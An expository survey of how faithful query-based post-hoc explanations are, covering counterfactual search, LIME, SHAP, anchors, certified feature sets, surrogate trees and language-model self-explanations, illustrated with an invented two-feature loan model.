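# Faithfulness of explanations obtained by querying the model

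## What querying a model for an explanation means

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's decision, produced after training by some means other than reading the model itself. People want such accounts because many useful models are too complex to read. Anyone can follow a short list of lending rules, but even the engineers who built a neural network can't understand it by reading its millions of adjustable numbers. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides research on the problem into work on transparency, which studies how a model works, and work on post-hoc explanation, which studies what other information we can get from the model. That information may be useful even if we don't understand the mechanism. Lipton considered human explanations post-hoc too, since people may decide by one process and explain by another.

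Querying a model means sending it inputs and working only from what it returns. An auditor or a refused customer can often do nothing else. Querying can produce explanations of a single decision or of the whole model, which *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) calls "local" and "global" explanations respectively. Several procedures count as querying, and they provide quite different kinds of evidence.

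In an invented example, a lender's model takes two numbers, income and debt, both in thousands. It approves an application if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 10, or if income is at least 80, whatever the debt. The model rejects an applicant with income 35 and debt 8, who cannot see the rule and wants to know why. Because the rule is so short, we can check any explanation against it, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

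### Faithful, plausible, or both

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier papers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what actually determined the model's output. Suppose someone tells the applicant that the debt was too high. This explanation is plausible, because lenders often turn people down over debt, but it is unfaithful, because the debt of 8 was within the model's limit and it was the income that fell short.

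An explanation can also describe a model accurately while giving an absurd reason for its decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. Their explanation method traced one of its decisions to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. The explanation still fits the classifier, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

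A developer can easily produce plausible explanations by training a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, but the results may have nothing to do with the model they describe. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call the explanations that language models give of their own answers "highly plausible, questionably faithful", and cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

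Asking people to rate explanations does not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if raters understood the model well enough to judge an explanation, nobody would need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented what mattered to the model. Comparing explanations with the reasons a person would give does not measure faithfulness either, because a model can be wrong for reasons no person would give, and a faithful explanation has to report those reasons.

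Fidelity is narrower and can be measured. It is the share of a set of inputs on which the explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the model, whether or not the model is right. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes the calculation as ordinary accuracy scoring with the black box's outputs in place of the true labels. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, apply a related idea to explanations that are not rules. They add up the effects that an explanation assigns to each input feature and measure how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on data not used for the explanation.

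A high fidelity score does not show that an explanation is faithful. A table listing the correct decision for every pair of income and debt would match the loan model on every input but work nothing like it. Inferring matching reasoning from matching outputs requires the assumption, stated by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report that the field relies on this assumption but do not endorse it. They also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful. An explanation simpler than the model omits information, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and it is useful to find out how often and where.

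### Recording, imitating and asking

The simplest way to query a model is to run it on a chosen input and record the output. If the applicant's income is raised from 35 to 40 and the debt stays at 8, the loan model approves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people explanations of this form. In their example, a customer refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of some variables' actual values, alternative values for them, and the different result the model would have returned with everything else held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, without requiring anyone to know how the model works internally.

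Other methods use the model's outputs to score parts of an input. Occlusion, for instance, deletes one word from a sentence and takes the change in the model's prediction as that word's importance. All these methods build explanations from records of what the model did. Those records stay true as long as the model always returns the same output for the same input, which is the reason for calling such explanations faithful by construction.

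One can also use the outputs to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original and is easier for people to read. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik in the mid-1990s, describes Trepan, a program that builds a decision tree, or branching series of tests, by querying a neural network. Trepan used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test, and when it had too few, it generated new inputs and ran the network on them. On four datasets, the trees agreed with the network on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. On the heart-disease data, the tree matched the network for 94.1% of patients but the true diagnosis for only 81.8%, which shows how far fidelity to the network can differ from accuracy.

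Trepan imitates a whole network, whereas LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the religious posts, imitates a model only near one input. LIME makes many altered copies of that input, for example by deleting words, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the outputs, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The sum should match the model near that input but may be wrong elsewhere.

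Suppose an analyst queries the loan model around the refused applicant and varies only the income. The model approves every case at 40 or above and refuses every case below 40. The obvious surrogate is "an income of 40 is enough". The outputs are recorded facts, but the rule is an inference from them, and it fails for an applicant with income 45 and debt 12, whom the model refuses. As a predictor, the rule has a fidelity of 100% among applicants with debts of 10 or less, but zero among those with larger debts and incomes from 40 up to 80.

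People can make this inference without software. An applicant who hears that 40 would have brought approval may well conclude that the threshold is 40. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related problem in text classifiers that first select some words and then decide from those words alone. The selection is faithful in a strict sense, since the deciding stage receives nothing else. But the selecting stage could encode a verdict in the position of the words or the number of commas, which would mislead a reader who assumed that the words' meaning drove the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that getting the causes right is not enough, because people also read intentions into an explanation, and those intentions have to match what the model does.

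One can also ask a language model for its reasons. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) call the answer a self-explanation and point out that the approach is new, because explanations previously came from a separate model or algorithm rather than from the model that made the prediction.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tried all these procedures on one task, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as two listings for a camera. One of their tools edits a record until the model's answer flips. Another masks parts of the records, runs the model on each version, and fits a surrogate whose coefficients serve as importance scores. They also prompted language models to give importance scores directly. The prompt said what the scores should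 represent and how to lay them out, and left open how to arrive at them. So the scores resemble a surrogate's coefficients, but nothing in the procedure ties them to recorded outputs. When the researchers asked the models how they had worked the scores out, different models described largely inconsistent procedures. The attraction is cost, since a self-explanation arrives along with the prediction and the other tools need many extra runs. (Teofili and colleagues keep the term "post-hoc" for those other tools. In the wider sense used here, it also takes in a self-explanation that follows the answer.)

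Suppose a language model replaces the lender and decides by the same rule. Asked for its reasons, it might reply, "Your debt was too high." The log now has one more entry, with the question as input and this sentence as output. The entry proves that the model generated the sentence, not that the sentence is true, but the sentence has consequences we can check. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) likens a self-explanation to a surrogate, which, if it is faithful, should help an observer predict the model's answers on related inputs. An applicant who believed the sentence about debt would expect approval with the debt paid off, but the model still refuses at income 35 and debt 0. Since less debt never hurts an applicant under this rule, lowering the debt alone would not have helped.

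The procedures can also be combined. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) has a language model classify a text, edit the text in a way meant to change its own answer, and then classify the edited version. The edit is a self-explanation and, like any other, may be mistaken, but the second classification shows whether the answer changed.

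### Before the answer or after it

Language models can also explain their reasoning before they answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model generates intermediate steps and then a conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) compares explaining before answering (explain-then-predict) with explaining afterward (predict-and-explain) on film reviews. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) treats chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations as separate kinds of self-explanation.

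The order matters because a language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what is already there. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, writes this out. Let x be the input, t the reasoning and y the answer. With the reasoning first, the probability of the whole output is

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t),

so the answer depends on the reasoning as well as on the input. With an explanation e written afterwards, the corresponding product is p(y | x) · p(e | x, y). Here e does not appear in the factor for y at all. The answer was fixed before the first word of the explanation existed, and the explanation could have been quite different without changing it.

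Reasoning written before an answer can influence that answer, but it may not. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They tried to predict the models' final answers to yes-or-no questions from their internal activity just before they began to reason in writing. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.988 to 1.000 for spotting anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to help the models most. The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task.

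Cox and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning, although the reasoning appears before the answer in the text. It is easier to find in small models answering short yes-or-no questions, since many of the questions need no working out. Still, the finding shows that one cannot tell from the order of the text alone whether an answer came from the reasoning above it. If the language model acting as the lender had written its remark about debt before refusing the application, the applicant would have somewhat more reason to take the remark seriously, but would still have to check it.

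The applicant has now heard that the model approves at income 40 and debt 8, that an income of 40 is enough, and that the debt was too high. All three statements sound reasonable to someone who cannot see the rule. Which of them need a test, and what kind?

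## What the model's own outputs guarantee

The applicant's first statement, that the model approves at income 40 and debt 8, records what the model did when queried, so it needs no further testing on other applicants.

The argument for faithfulness by construction starts from cases such as counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation consists of two claims: that the model gives output y on the actual input x, and that it gives a different output y′ on a changed input x′. The search for the explanation runs the model on both inputs, so both claims are true of the model. The explanation covers only those two inputs, so its fidelity is 100%. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, write that counterfactuals "always achieve full fidelity by construction", because the search queries the black-box classifier itself rather than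 a proxy.

They contrast this with surrogates. A surrogate that reproduces 99% of a model's predictions is "useless and potentially misleading" on the other 1%. If a lender uses a model to decide 100,000 applications and explains each decision with a decision tree of that quality, about 1,000 people will receive reasons for a decision the model did not make. One extra query per applicant would catch these cases by showing whether the tree and the model agree. It would not catch cases where both refuse an applicant for different reasons, such as the tree because of debt and the model because of income.

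### Searching for the nearest change

Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a counterfactual into an optimization problem. Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Their method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's output on the candidate input and y′ is the output the applicant wants, so the squared term is zero when the two are equal. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far the candidate is from the applicant's real data, and λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to that distance. In practice one solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

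For the distance, they add up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

The divisor measures how much people typically differ on feature k, so a change counts as small if it is smaller than that. Summing absolute changes rather than squared changes tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to read.

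For the same model, the choice of distance measure determines which correct explanation an applicant receives. Suppose a loan model refuses someone with income 70 and debt 16, but would approve them if their income rose to 80 or their debt fell to 10. The search divides each change by that feature's deviation in the applicant's town and returns the change with the smaller result. If the deviation is 10 for income and 4 for debt, the income change has a distance of 10/10 = 1 and the debt change has a distance of 6/4 = 1.5, so the search returns the income change. In a town where incomes are more alike, with a deviation of 5, the income change has a distance of 2, so the search returns the debt change.

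The guarantee covers only valid counterfactuals, and a search can fail to find one. The search balances reaching the desired output against staying close to the original input, so it may settle on an input that the model still classifies the old way. Querying the model on that input reveals the failure. Showing that a counterfactual is the closest one is harder, because the search can get stuck at a solution that is only the best among those nearby. To reduce this risk, Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result. Our applicant can therefore rely on "80 would have been enough" but has weaker grounds for "nothing less would have been enough". The usual optimizers also need gradients, which the loan model doesn't provide because it outputs only yes or no. Some methods need only queries, such as Growing Spheres, which samples inputs at increasing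 distances until the model gives a different answer. A record of the model's outputs describes only the version that was queried. Lenders update their models, so Wachter and colleagues recommend computing counterfactuals at the time of the decision or archiving a copy of the model.

Their own experiments show that an explanation can be valid even if it describes a student who could not exist. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes to each student's inputs that would bring the prediction to the average. When they measured the changes by plain squared distance, the search returned race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although race is coded only as 0 or 1 in the data. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from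 3.7 to −1.6. These impossible inputs are valid because the network does return about the average score for them. Rescaling the features brought the values back into a normal range.

Wachter and colleagues found that the constrained search changed race to white for every black student in their examples, which shows that the prediction depended on race. They warn against concluding that race didn't matter for the white students just because the search left it unchanged. A counterfactual identifies only some of the facts a decision depended on, and race can affect a prediction even when the search finds a smaller change that doesn't involve race.

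### One 9 and three 7s

Fidelity also doesn't distinguish between valid counterfactuals. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, trained a simple neural network to recognize handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy. They then used three methods to turn a correctly classified 9 into a 7. Wachter's search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the 9. A method by Schut and colleagues, which looks for inputs that the model classifies with confidence, returned what looked like an adversarial example, an input altered to fool a classifier. REVISE, which searches only among images that a separate generative model can produce, returned a much more convincing 7. The classifier gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

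All three therefore have full fidelity. The convincing 7 is the most plausible, but its shape may come more from the generative model, which learned from real digits what a 7 looks like, than from the classifier. The almost untouched 9 shows that a much smaller edit was enough to change the classifier's output.

Altmeyer and colleagues propose a different standard, under which a counterfactual is faithful if it could be a sample from p_θ(x | y⁺), the distribution of inputs that the model with parameters θ has learned to associate with the target class y⁺. They call a counterfactual plausible if it could be a sample from the real distribution of that class.

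A classifier does not come with a distribution of inputs for each class, so the method extracts one. It starts from random noise and repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that raises the classifier's raw score for "seven", adding a little fresh noise at each step. After many steps, the result is an image of what the classifier treats as a 7. Unfaithfulness is defined as the average distance from the counterfactual to a set of these images, and implausibility as its average distance to real training examples of the class.

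They also built a search method, ECCCo, that adds two penalties to Wachter's objective. One grows as the raw score for the target class falls, and the other as more labels remain credible for the input. They compared ECCCo with the other methods on eight datasets. On Californian house prices, with a group of ordinary neural networks as the model, ECCCo scored 3.69 for unfaithfulness, against 3.96 for REVISE and 4.04 for Wachter's search (lower is better). It was also the least plausible, scoring 1.94 for implausibility against 0.58 for REVISE and 1.13 for Wachter's search. With networks that had also learned to model their inputs, ECCCo and REVISE were about equally faithful, at 1.40 and 1.39 against 1.71 for Wachter's search. Both were also more plausible than Wachter's search.

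This supports the idea that a realistic counterfactual can misrepresent a model that has learned something unrealistic. It is weaker evidence for ranking the methods. ECCCo's search raises the raw score, and the samples it is judged against were generated by raising the same score, which favors ECCCo. With the simple digit classifier, ECCCo scored only slightly better than Wachter's search (0.243 against 0.247). Computing the measure also requires gradients, which decision trees don't have and outsiders usually can't get.

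Which counterfactual is more useful depends on the question someone is asking. Under this definition, a counterfactual scores well if it resembles a typical 7 by the classifier's standards. The nearly unchanged 9 scores worse, but it shows that a few faint changes are enough to alter the classifier's answer on this image. Someone who wants to know what this decision depended on may learn more from it than from a typical 7.

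### Flips in odd places

A classifier returns an output even for inputs unlike anything in its training data, and a search for a counterfactual may end at one of those inputs. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing into another class. To check this with queries, they sample many points, run the classifier on them, and link close neighbors that get the same label. A chain of links from the counterfactual to such a training example counts as a path.

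They first measured how common unjustified counterfactuals are. Around each test case, they sampled points inside a ball that reached to the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals in the ball. On criminal-recidivism data, with a random forest of 200 trees, an average of 26.6% of the counterfactuals were unjustified, compared with 0.05% on a small dataset of iris flowers. They then ran three search methods on the riskiest cases, where at least a quarter of the counterfactuals were unjustified. On the iris data, two of the methods returned a justified counterfactual only 63% of the time, while on the recidivism data all three did so at least 94% of the time.

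How often counterfactuals are disconnected from the training data depends heavily on the classifier. Logistic regression, by design, has no isolated regions. In the workshop paper *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) deliberately chose a setting that made a classifier form small regions without training data. In that setting, 17.8% of the counterfactuals had no connection to any training example.

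An unjustified counterfactual correctly describes the classifier's behavior but may still be useless. For example, a doctor gains little from learning that a diagnosis would have changed under a combination of test results unlike any known case. Laugel and colleagues want explanations to be faithful to the training data and the classifier, and they conclude that no existing post-hoc method satisfactorily achieves both.

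*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from recidivism data. The model predicted that a man would reoffend, and the counterfactual method DiCE reported that the prediction would have been the opposite if he had committed five juvenile crimes instead of one. Sun and colleagues call this nonsensical and blame the method, which can choose any input that gives the desired output, however odd. But the model does return the lower risk for that input, and anyone auditing the model would want to know. Replacing the counterfactual with a more sensible one would make the explanation more plausible but hide the model's defect.

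Their alternative restricts the changes to replacing a person's values with reference values, such as those typical of people with the other outcome, and looks for the fewest replacements that flip the output. They call the resulting explanations "completely faithful". This is right for the narrow claim that the reported replacements flip the output, since each combination has been run through the model. If the search tries every single replacement, then every pair, and so on, it also guarantees that no smaller set of replacements works, which Wachter's search cannot do. Both guarantees hold only for the chosen reference values. When the researchers ruled out changes to age and gender, no combination of replacements flipped the output of a linear model trained on the recidivism data for 34% of the people whose outputs they tried to explain.

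### From records to rules

The applicant's second statement, that an income of 40 is enough, covers inputs nobody has tried. A what-if curve gives limited evidence about such inputs by varying one feature, holding the others fixed, and plotting the output. Each plotted point records an actual output, but the line between points is a guess. If an analyst tries incomes of 20, 60 and 100 with a debt of 8, and the model refuses the first and approves the other two, the threshold could lie anywhere between 20 and 60.

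Partial dependence plots average such curves over many people to describe the model as a whole. For two applicants with debts of 8 and 20, the average at income 50 is one half, because the model approves one and refuses the other. This is an exact average of the model's outputs, but it doesn't describe the output for either applicant.

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) aim for rules with a known reliability. An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "if income is between 40 and 79, the model approves", whose conditions come from one input and are meant to be enough for the model's output on that input. Its precision is the probability that the model gives the same output on a random input that satisfies the rule. The algorithm starts with no conditions and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the estimated precision. It estimates precision by generating inputs that satisfy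 the rule and running the model on them. The Alan Turing Institute notes in its description of the method that this takes extensive sampling. Features such as income also have to be divided into ranges first, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

With enough samples, the estimate is accurate with high probability, but only for the kind of inputs the algorithm generated. For example, the precision of the income rule above is the share of applicants with debts of 10 or less, so it is 90% in a population where nine in ten have such debts and 50% where half do.

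*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) examines what can be proved about rules of this kind. It considers a model with n yes-or-no features. A set of features is a certificate with error ε if the output changes with probability at most ε when those features keep their values and a fair coin sets each of the others. A certificate with zero error would be useful to an applicant, because it means that nothing else about the application could have changed the result. But for an arbitrary model, even checking such a certificate may take a query for every setting of the other features. With 30 features, five of them fixed, that is 2²⁵, or about 34 million queries.

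If a small error ε is acceptable, checking a certificate takes relatively few queries. The procedure of Blanc and colleagues tests a finished certificate on random inputs. It needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² of them, where δ is the chance that the test gives a wrong result. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is roughly 1,800 queries, up to a constant factor, however many features the model has.

Finding a small certificate is harder than checking one, and the search that anchors use can fail badly. Suppose a model has 100 features and its output depends only on whether two of them are equal. Those two features are a perfect certificate. But fixing any single feature, including either of those two, leaves both outputs equally likely, so the search has no basis for choosing one feature over another. It may collect all 98 irrelevant features along with the two that matter, producing a rule that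 is precise but nearly worthless as an explanation.

Blanc and colleagues instead add, at each step, the feature that most stabilizes the output against random changes to the rest. They prove that for most inputs this yields a certificate with error ε. The number of queries is polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the average size of the smallest zero-error certificates, where δ is now the share of inputs on which the method may fail. That polynomial can still be enormous, since the proof's bound on the certificate's size includes a factor of 1/(εδ)⁹, which is later cubed. If the smallest zero-error certificates average two features and ε and δ are both 0.1, the bound exceeds 10⁵⁸ features before any constants. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but an auditor can't use the theorem to estimate the number of queries needed. The theorem also assumes yes-or-no features set by coin flips, which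 Blanc and colleagues name as its main limitation.

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, eliminated the errors for monotone models, in which switching a feature from no to yes never turns an approval into a refusal. If such a model approves an applicant with the chosen features set to yes and all others set to no, it must approve everyone who has the chosen features, so one query can certify many inputs. Dana Angluin's older algorithm uses this fact to discard unneeded features one at a time, with n queries for n features. Blanc and colleagues need on the order of k⁸ log n queries, where k is the largest certificate size any input requires, so their method uses fewer queries only when n is huge and k is small. For models without this structure, they prove that the number of queries must grow at least as fast as 2ᵏ.

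The loan model is also monotone, since more income or less debt never turns an approval into a rejection. A single approval at income 40 and debt 10 therefore guarantees approval for everyone with at least that income and at most that debt. The lender can infer this from the one query only if they already know that the model is monotone, for instance because the engineers built it that way.

### Scores for features

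A feature attribution summarizes the model's behavior as one number per feature. The simplest is the gradient, the slope of the output at the given input, which one can compute from the model or estimate by making tiny changes to the input. At income 35 and debt 8, the loan model's slope is zero for both features, because a slight change in either brings the same refusal. These slopes are exact, but they would badly mislead an applicant who took them to mean that income doesn't matter. In an example from Wachter and colleagues with a curved score function, a straight line along the exact slope at one point gives a score of −10 at the value −2.5, where the true score is 91.5.

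LIME approximates the original model f over a region instead of at a point. From a family of simple models, Ribeiro and colleagues choose a model g that keeps both L(f, g, πₓ) and Ω(g) small. L is the disagreement between g and f under the closeness weighting πₓ, and Ω is the complexity of g, which for a weighted sum could be the number of features with a nonzero weight. This allows some disagreement with f in exchange for simplicity. The model's outputs on LIME's altered copies of the input are records, but the weights in g are estimates that depend on how much the copies differ from the input. For example, the loan model refuses everyone with an income from 30 to 39, so a line fitted only to that range is flat, while a line fitted to incomes from 20 to 60 rises. Wachter and colleagues fitted lines over different ranges around the same point of their curve, and some rose while others fell.

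*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores features with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players. The calculation starts from an input with replacement values for every feature, then restores the applicant's real values one at a time and records how the output changes. A feature's score is the average change in output when its real value is restored, taken over all possible orders.

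The result depends on the replacement values. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and start from income 60 and debt 20, which the loan model refuses. Restoring the applicant's debt of 8 brings approval, so debt earns +1, and restoring the income of 35 then brings refusal, so income earns −1. In the opposite order neither step changes anything. The averages are −½ for income and +½ for debt. Other starting points give other scores for the same applicant and the same model:

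| Replacement values | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income 60, debt 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Income 60, debt 20 | −½ | +½ |
| Income 30, debt 20 | 0 | 0 |

All of these are exact. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one method in a certain class of scoring methods has a set of desirable properties, but their proof concerns how to divide up the changes, and someone still has to decide what it means to remove a feature. Exact scores also require the model's output for every combination of real and replacement values. With 20 features, that is about a million queries for a single set of replacement values. Software often samples the combinations instead, which adds statistical error.

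Researchers disagree about whether SHAP is a surrogate. Both papers by Altmeyer and colleagues group it with LIME as a local surrogate method, whereas Laugel and colleagues list it separately, among methods that compute coefficients. Both views are defensible, because KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, while an exact Shapley value is an average of recorded differences.

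The label determines what there is to test. Exact Shapley values need no fidelity test if they are read as a summary of records, but if they are read as a surrogate, they predict outputs and can be wrong. In the second row of the table, for example, adding the debt score to the starting output of 0 gives a prediction of ½ for an applicant with income 60 and debt 8. The correct output is 1, because the model approves that applicant, and the calculation of the scores had already used that output. People who use the scores to guess what would happen to someone else, or to themselves after a change, are treating SHAP as a surrogate, whatever its inventors call it.

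Sun and colleagues ranked features by their LIME or SHAP scores and replaced them with reference values in that order until the prediction flipped. On recidivism data with seven features, they had to replace about half of the features on average, more than with their own search. A high LIME or SHAP score therefore doesn't mean that changing the feature would change the decision.

Both methods also depend on the model's outputs for artificial inputs. Altmeyer and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this to make a strongly biased model look harmless. The records would all still be true, but they would describe inputs that no real applicant has.

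### Method by method

A global surrogate tree offers the weakest guarantee of the output-based methods, because the path an applicant follows through the tree is a certificate for the tree's decision but may not be one for the model's. Blanc and colleagues add that many complex models cannot be approximated well by a tree of manageable size. Their algorithm avoids this problem by computing only the path it needs through a tree that may be too large to build.

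The table separates what each method's recorded outputs establish from what a reader infers beyond them. It applies to a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

| Method | Guaranteed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | The model gives the other output on this changed input | No smaller change would work; the unchanged features did not matter |
| Search through a generative model | The same, once the final input has gone through the model | The changes reflect the model and not the generator |
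| What-if curve | The output at each plotted point | The output between points and for other people |
| Anchor | With high probability, the rule's precision on generated inputs | Its precision on real inputs; every condition is relevant |
| Certified feature set | For most inputs, a limit on the error when coin flips set the other features; for monotone models, no error | For the coin-flip version, the error on real inputs |
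| Exact Shapley values | The average output change relative to the chosen replacement values | The replacement values suit the question; the scores apply to other inputs |
| Sampled Shapley values | An estimate of that average | The same, and the sample was large enough |
| Gradient | The slope at this input | The effect of any larger change |
| LIME | The outputs on the altered copies | The fitted weights describe the model near the input |
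| Global surrogate tree | The outputs on the inputs used to fit the tree | The tree's reason for a decision is the model's reason |
| Self-explanation | The model generated these words | Everything the words state |

Self-explanations come last because the record supports none of their content. The by-construction argument works for a counterfactual found by querying the model because the explanation states only what the queries showed. It doesn't extend to a self-explanation such as "Your debt was too high." The model produced that sentence, just as it produced the refusal, but the sentence describes an earlier decision, and nobody varied the debt to see what would happen. A counterfactual that a language model writes is also unsupported until someone runs the model on the changed input.

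## When a test sample is needed

How much testing an explanation needs depends on how many inputs it covers. A recorded output, such as the approval at income 40 and debt 8, covers one input and needs no sample. A rule such as "an income of 40 is enough" needs a sample of the people it covers. A lender's claim that its explanations are generally reliable covers every applicant who will get one, so checking it takes a sample of those applicants and the explanation each would receive.

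The claim that a counterfactual is the nearest one is also a rule, because it implies that every input closer to the applicant's own gets the original output. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, suggest testing it as a rule. A sample of those closer inputs shows how often the rule holds.

### Fidelity without true labels

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, distinguish two versions of fidelity. One is the share of a fixed set of inputs on which the explanation and the model agree. Anyone with the set can calculate this exactly, but the result describes only that set. The other is the probability that the explanation and the model agree on a random input from some population. This probability is usually what people want to know, but a sample gives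 only an estimate of it.

Neither version needs true labels. A lender can measure how well a surrogate imitates its model by running both on a set of applications and comparing the outputs. To measure the model's accuracy, the lender would have to wait years to see which borrowers repay, and it would never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

As with Trepan's heart-disease tree, high fidelity does not guarantee accuracy. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Several surrogates with high fidelity predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. They matched most of the networks' behavior but missed the part that made the networks better than a simpler model.

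For a finished explanation and fresh inputs, the sample can be fairly small. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 random inputs give an estimate within 0.05 of the true fidelity with 95% confidence, however complicated the model is. The inputs have to be fresh because a program that fits a tree chooses among many possible trees, and one of them may match the fitting data by luck. Ozaki and colleagues build on a classical result that allows for this. If a tree matches the model on all m inputs used to fit it, its fidelity is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

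m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ),

where |H| is the number of trees the program could have returned. With a million possible trees and ε and δ both at 0.05, that is about 340 inputs. Their own version tolerates a few mismatches, but it assumes that one of the possible trees matches the model exactly, which is a lot to ask of a small tree and a neural network.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Fidelity suits explanations that predict outputs. A highlighted word or a stated reason does not obviously predict anything, so Dasgupta and colleagues define two other measures. They write f(x) for the model's output on input x, e(x) for the explanation of that output, and μ for the distribution of inputs that arise in practice. With x′ drawn at random from μ, the measures at x are

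consistency: mᶜ(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ]

sufficiency: mˢ(x) = Pr[ f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ ].

Averaging over x gives a score for the whole explainer. In the paper's example, a classifier labels a photo "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency depends on how the classifier labels the other photos that get this explanation. Sufficiency depends on how it labels all photos that contain a zebra, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

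Suppose our lender tells every approved applicant "Your income was at least 40" and never tells a refused applicant this. The explanation has a consistency of 100%, but its sufficiency is lower because the lender refuses some people with incomes above 40 because of their debts.

Dasgupta and colleagues found the same gap on Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one farm worker, the anchors method produced a rule that it gave as the explanation for 2,364 people in all. The model predicted low earnings for all of them, so the estimated consistency was 1. But the rule held for 7,438 people, and the model predicted low earnings for only 7,049 of them, a sufficiency of 0.95. When the researchers required higher precision, the method produced a rule with a sufficiency of 0.98, but it held for only 1,690 people and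 was the explanation for 53.

Consistency is the weaker test, since it only checks whether the explanation determines the output. SHAP passes perfectly because its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same output. Any explanation that repeats the decision also passes. LIME can fail, as Dasgupta and colleagues showed with a model that returns 1 when its two inputs have the same sign. They ran LIME on the points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5). The model gives these points different outputs, but LIME gave both the same explanation, with a weight of 0.44 for the second feature and none for the first.

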